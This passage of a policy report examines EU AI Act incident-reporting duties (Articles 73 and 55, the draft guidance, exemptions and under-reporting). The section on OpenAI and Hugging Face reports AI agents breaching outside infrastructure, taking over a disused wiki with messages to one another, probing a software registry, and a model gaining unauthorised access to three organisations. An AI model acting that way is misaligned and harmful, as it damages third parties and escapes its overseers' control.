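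In the investigation, the earlier version ranks the same recording as urgent. With that ranking, an ambulance would have arrived in 12 minutes, and the doctors the provider consults believe the man would probably have survived. Under the draft's test, the misheard word therefore caused his death. If the doctors had concluded he would have died anyway, the provider would have closed the case as not reportable and given its reasons.

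### The form and the unfinished guidance

The European Commission's draft form has five sections, covering administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and general comments. The provider uses it to report what went wrong, its effects and likely cause, the software version in use, and whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment. The provider can mark a report as initial, follow-up or final, and must list other authorities it has informed. Submitting the form is not an admission that the system failed or caused the harm, which should make early reporting easier.

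Parts of the form fit physical products better than software. It has fields for serial and lot numbers, and its only question about scale is the estimated number of "users affected". The users of a recruitment tool are recruiters, so a literal answer would leave out the rejected applicants. The form also has no box for a widespread infringement, even though these must be reported within two days.

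The guidance is incomplete. Several lists end in a placeholder, including those on environmental harm, changes that could affect evidence, and when a provider counts as unreachable. The example for medical devices is blank, and the sentence on when to involve notified bodies is unfinished. The Commission also postpones much of its explanation of how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments from 26 September to 7 November 2025, particularly examples of overlap with other reporting regimes. The questionnaire, the Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, also covered definitions, practical cases and the form. Respondents could explain why they disagreed with an example and suggest others. DLA Piper reported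 during the consultation that industry had broadly criticised the terms in the Act's definition as vague or undefined.

The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was eight weeks late. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The Commission later planned to develop the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

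As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published a final version of the guidance. A Latvijas Banka page written after the Omnibus still lists it as a draft. The page also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty, which supports the view that Article 73 has no practical effect before those dates. The draft predates the Omnibus, so it does not cover reporting high-risk incidents to the AI Office.

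## What falls outside the duties, and the dispute over scope

Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems, so the maker of an ordinary chatbot does not have to report incidents under it. Some high-risk systems are also wholly or partly exempt, usually because another law already requires reporting.

| High-risk system | What the provider reports under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Medical device | Only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations |
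| Lift, toy or other product in Section A of Annex I | Every serious incident |
| Car, aircraft, machine or other product in Section B of Annex I | Nothing |
| Annex III system whose provider has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law | Only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations |
| System on the market before the high-risk rules applied, with no significant design change since | Nothing (for systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030) |

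### Products with their own laws

Under Article 73(10), the maker of an AI medical device reports physical harm under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and reports only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If software misreads a scan and the patient dies, the maker reports the death to the medical-device authority. The maker may also have to report discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority, if the software misses more tumours in women than in men. Patients lose little protection against physical harm through this exemption, because the MDR also covers near misses.

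The Digital Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, but the Commission's pending proposal to amend the MDR would move them to Section B. Articles 72 and 73 would then no longer apply to them directly. The MDR has no equivalent duty to report infringements of fundamental rights, so that duty would disappear unless legislators added it to device law.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into product law for machinery, but not for aviation, which is also in Section B. In aviation law, the Commission need only take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which do not include post-market monitoring or incident reporting. The gap is probably small, because aviation has its own reporting law, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which covers events that could have endangered an aircraft.

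The Omnibus also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world trials of Section B products on terms that include Article 60's duty to report serious incidents. A carmaker could therefore have to report a fatal crash under the AI Act if it happened during such a trial, while the same crash after the car was sold would fall only under vehicle law.

In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission accepts that makers of lifts and toys may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under the law that covers the product.

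### Essential services and finance

Article 73(9) partially exempts providers of Annex III systems who are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other laws. The Commission's draft names three such laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) requires operators of essential services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours. The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major IT incidents.

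The Commission concludes that providers of AI for critical infrastructure need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. One of its examples is a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and repeatedly cuts off poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income.

The Commission's reading goes further than the statute, which exempts a system only if its provider is subject to the equivalent duty. CER and NIS2 mostly bind the companies that run essential services, so they may not cover a software firm that sells a control system to a water company. If that system destroyed the pumps, the water company would report the disruption, but under the Commission's reading the software firm would not have to send the AI authority its own analysis of the fault.

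The Commission's position is also inconsistent, because elsewhere in the draft it asks providers to treat an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. And if all AI for critical infrastructure were exempt, the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruptions would apply to very little.

The exemption matters less in finance. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system need not report an IT failure twice, but it must still report discrimination, which is the main danger. A vendor that sells such a system to banks is not a financial firm under DORA, so the full reporting duty still applies to it.

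### Older systems

The exemption for systems already on the market spares providers from certifying existing products again, but it also gives them a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. How much they may change is also unclear. Article 111(2) ends the exemption after "significant changes" in design, whereas Recital 39 of the Omnibus first says the design must remain "unchanged". The article is the binding text, so a minor repair should not end the exemption.

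Authorities will also have to interpret early incident figures with care. For several years the reports will mostly be about new or redesigned systems, so a low number will be weak evidence about the AI that most employers and banks use.

### Near misses and interacting systems

In the previous section's invented ambulance case, the provider had to report because a man died. If the dispatcher had noticed the wrong ranking and sent an ambulance at once, the same fault would not have caused a serious incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm. The MDR, CER and NIS2 also cover some such events.

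The usual defence of the narrower rule, as of the Commission's filter on rights infringements, is that authorities would otherwise receive more reports than they could use. Article 20 is a partial substitute for a broader rule, because it requires providers to tell the authorities about known risks even if nobody has been hurt. The dispatch software's provider would probably have to tell them after discovering that the software misheard the word "chest".

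But this depends on the provider recognising the danger from its own data. An authority that received reports of near misses from several providers might spot a common weakness that none of them could see alone. Periodic totals, like the MDR's trend reports, would provide much of this benefit without requiring providers to report every error separately.

Harm that arises from several systems acting together is harder to deal with. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunction of "an AI system", while the OECD's definition refers to "one or more AI systems". In the earlier example of a job site that shows engineering jobs mostly to men, the site's algorithm and the CV-screening tool may each meet their specifications but together exclude women.

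Article 73 may still apply when an incident arises from the interaction of two providers' AI systems, because an indirect causal link is enough. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse such interactions where relevant. In practice, each provider sees only its own data and can plausibly blame the other's system. The Act does not require them to investigate together.

### Discrimination that nobody notices

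Rejected job applicants rarely know that software has discriminated against them, because the pattern may appear only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The Commission's large-scale threshold would delay reports further.

Defenders of the Act can point to other ways for such cases to reach an authority. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Where the AI Office supervises the system, it can use its powers in response to a complaint even before opening a formal investigation.

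Equality bodies can also use Article 77 to see companies' documents. The Digital Omnibus now routes their requests through the market surveillance authority, but the bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

These routes are useful but don't replace a provider's report. A complainant needs some reason for suspicion. An equality body needs to know which system to ask about, so Article 77 will probably be most useful after a complaint or news report has identified one. Even then, the documents may not show whether the system discriminates, because Article 72 does not expressly require providers to compare outcomes by sex or ethnicity.

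### The argument over double reporting

Industry's main objections concern vague terms and duplicate reports. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) asked the Commission to limit reporting to genuinely serious harms and align it with existing laws. ITI, a technology trade group, wanted to "streamline" Article 73 with the duty to report personal-data breaches under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025).

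Liberties, a network of civil-liberties organisations, opposed this and asked the Commission to enforce Article 73 as written. It argued that providers should have to inform every relevant regulator, because otherwise the system would depend on regulators passing information to one another.

Industry is right that the reporting duties overlap. If a faulty AI system leaks medical records, its provider may have to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline and cybersecurity law at the same time. But GDPR breach reporting could not replace Article 73. If a recruitment tool discriminates without anyone losing, leaking or altering personal data, the employer has no data breach to report. A shared form or portal would save companies work without removing any of the duties.

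Neither side got everything it wanted. The Omnibus left the text of Article 73 unchanged, as Liberties had asked, but postponed the high-risk rules, a delay that Liberties had urged the Commission to reject "out of hand".

### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in effect, but this one has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

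The Act sets no deadlines in days for these reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, and companies may sign it voluntarily to help show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and 15 for other serious harm and infringements of fundamental rights.

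The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. The first report describes the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the provider's response. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must supply an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. In these respects the code is stricter than Article 73.

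### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The main test of this duty so far began on 21 July 2026. OpenAI announced that models it was testing had compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office. Article 73 did not apply, because the models were not part of a high-risk system.

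Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the rules do cover it, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

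Whether there is a duty to report depends largely on which model was involved. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe and its provider has reporting duties. But OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased internal research model, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the next attack involves only unreleased models, the argument for a duty to report will be much weaker, even if the damage is the same.

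The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental attack on another company may not count as such testing, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the Act to cover models still under test. Updating the Act would be the cleaner solution, since an attack does the same harm to its victim whether or not the model is on sale.

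It is also uncertain how severe an incident must be, because none of the four harms in Article 3(49) clearly covers a computer intrusion that causes no lasting damage. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches partly fills this gap, but some incidents fit none of the code's categories. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and filled it with about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. TNW noted that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied.

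Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that the company had not filed one. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had made no formal report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Outside researchers uncovered both cases, which exposes a weakness in both Article 55 and Article 73, since a provider can report only the incidents it notices.

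The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The questions to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

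*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A working reporting system should already have given the Commission the number of incidents.

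### How much goes unreported

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring and reporting leave public evidence. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other irrelevant cases. They used automated text analysis to search the reports and related data for signs of compliance, such as words about monitoring or notification.

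Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 in 77.1% of incidents, and no evidence of reporting in 82.9% of those to which they considered Article 73 applicable. These figures describe what journalists and other contributors wrote down, so they cannot show how many companies broke the law. A company may monitor its system closely without any news article mentioning it, and reports to authorities are normally confidential. The high-risk duties had no practical effect during the period, and the database includes incidents from outside the EU. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a limit of the records, though they label the 77.1% "non-compliance".

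In their most striking comparison, they rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected internally as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the other 456. But much of the difference comes from how they set up the test, because they used the method of detection as one sign of compliance.

Experience with medical devices gives better grounds for expecting under-reporting. In 1986, before US hospitals had a general legal duty to report, the General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the federal regulator. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined US incident reports on about 950 AI-based devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. Both findings come from the United States, so they do not give a rate for Europe.

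AI errors may be particularly easy to miss. When software wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor agrees, the hospital may record the case as a missed diagnosis and never examine the software.
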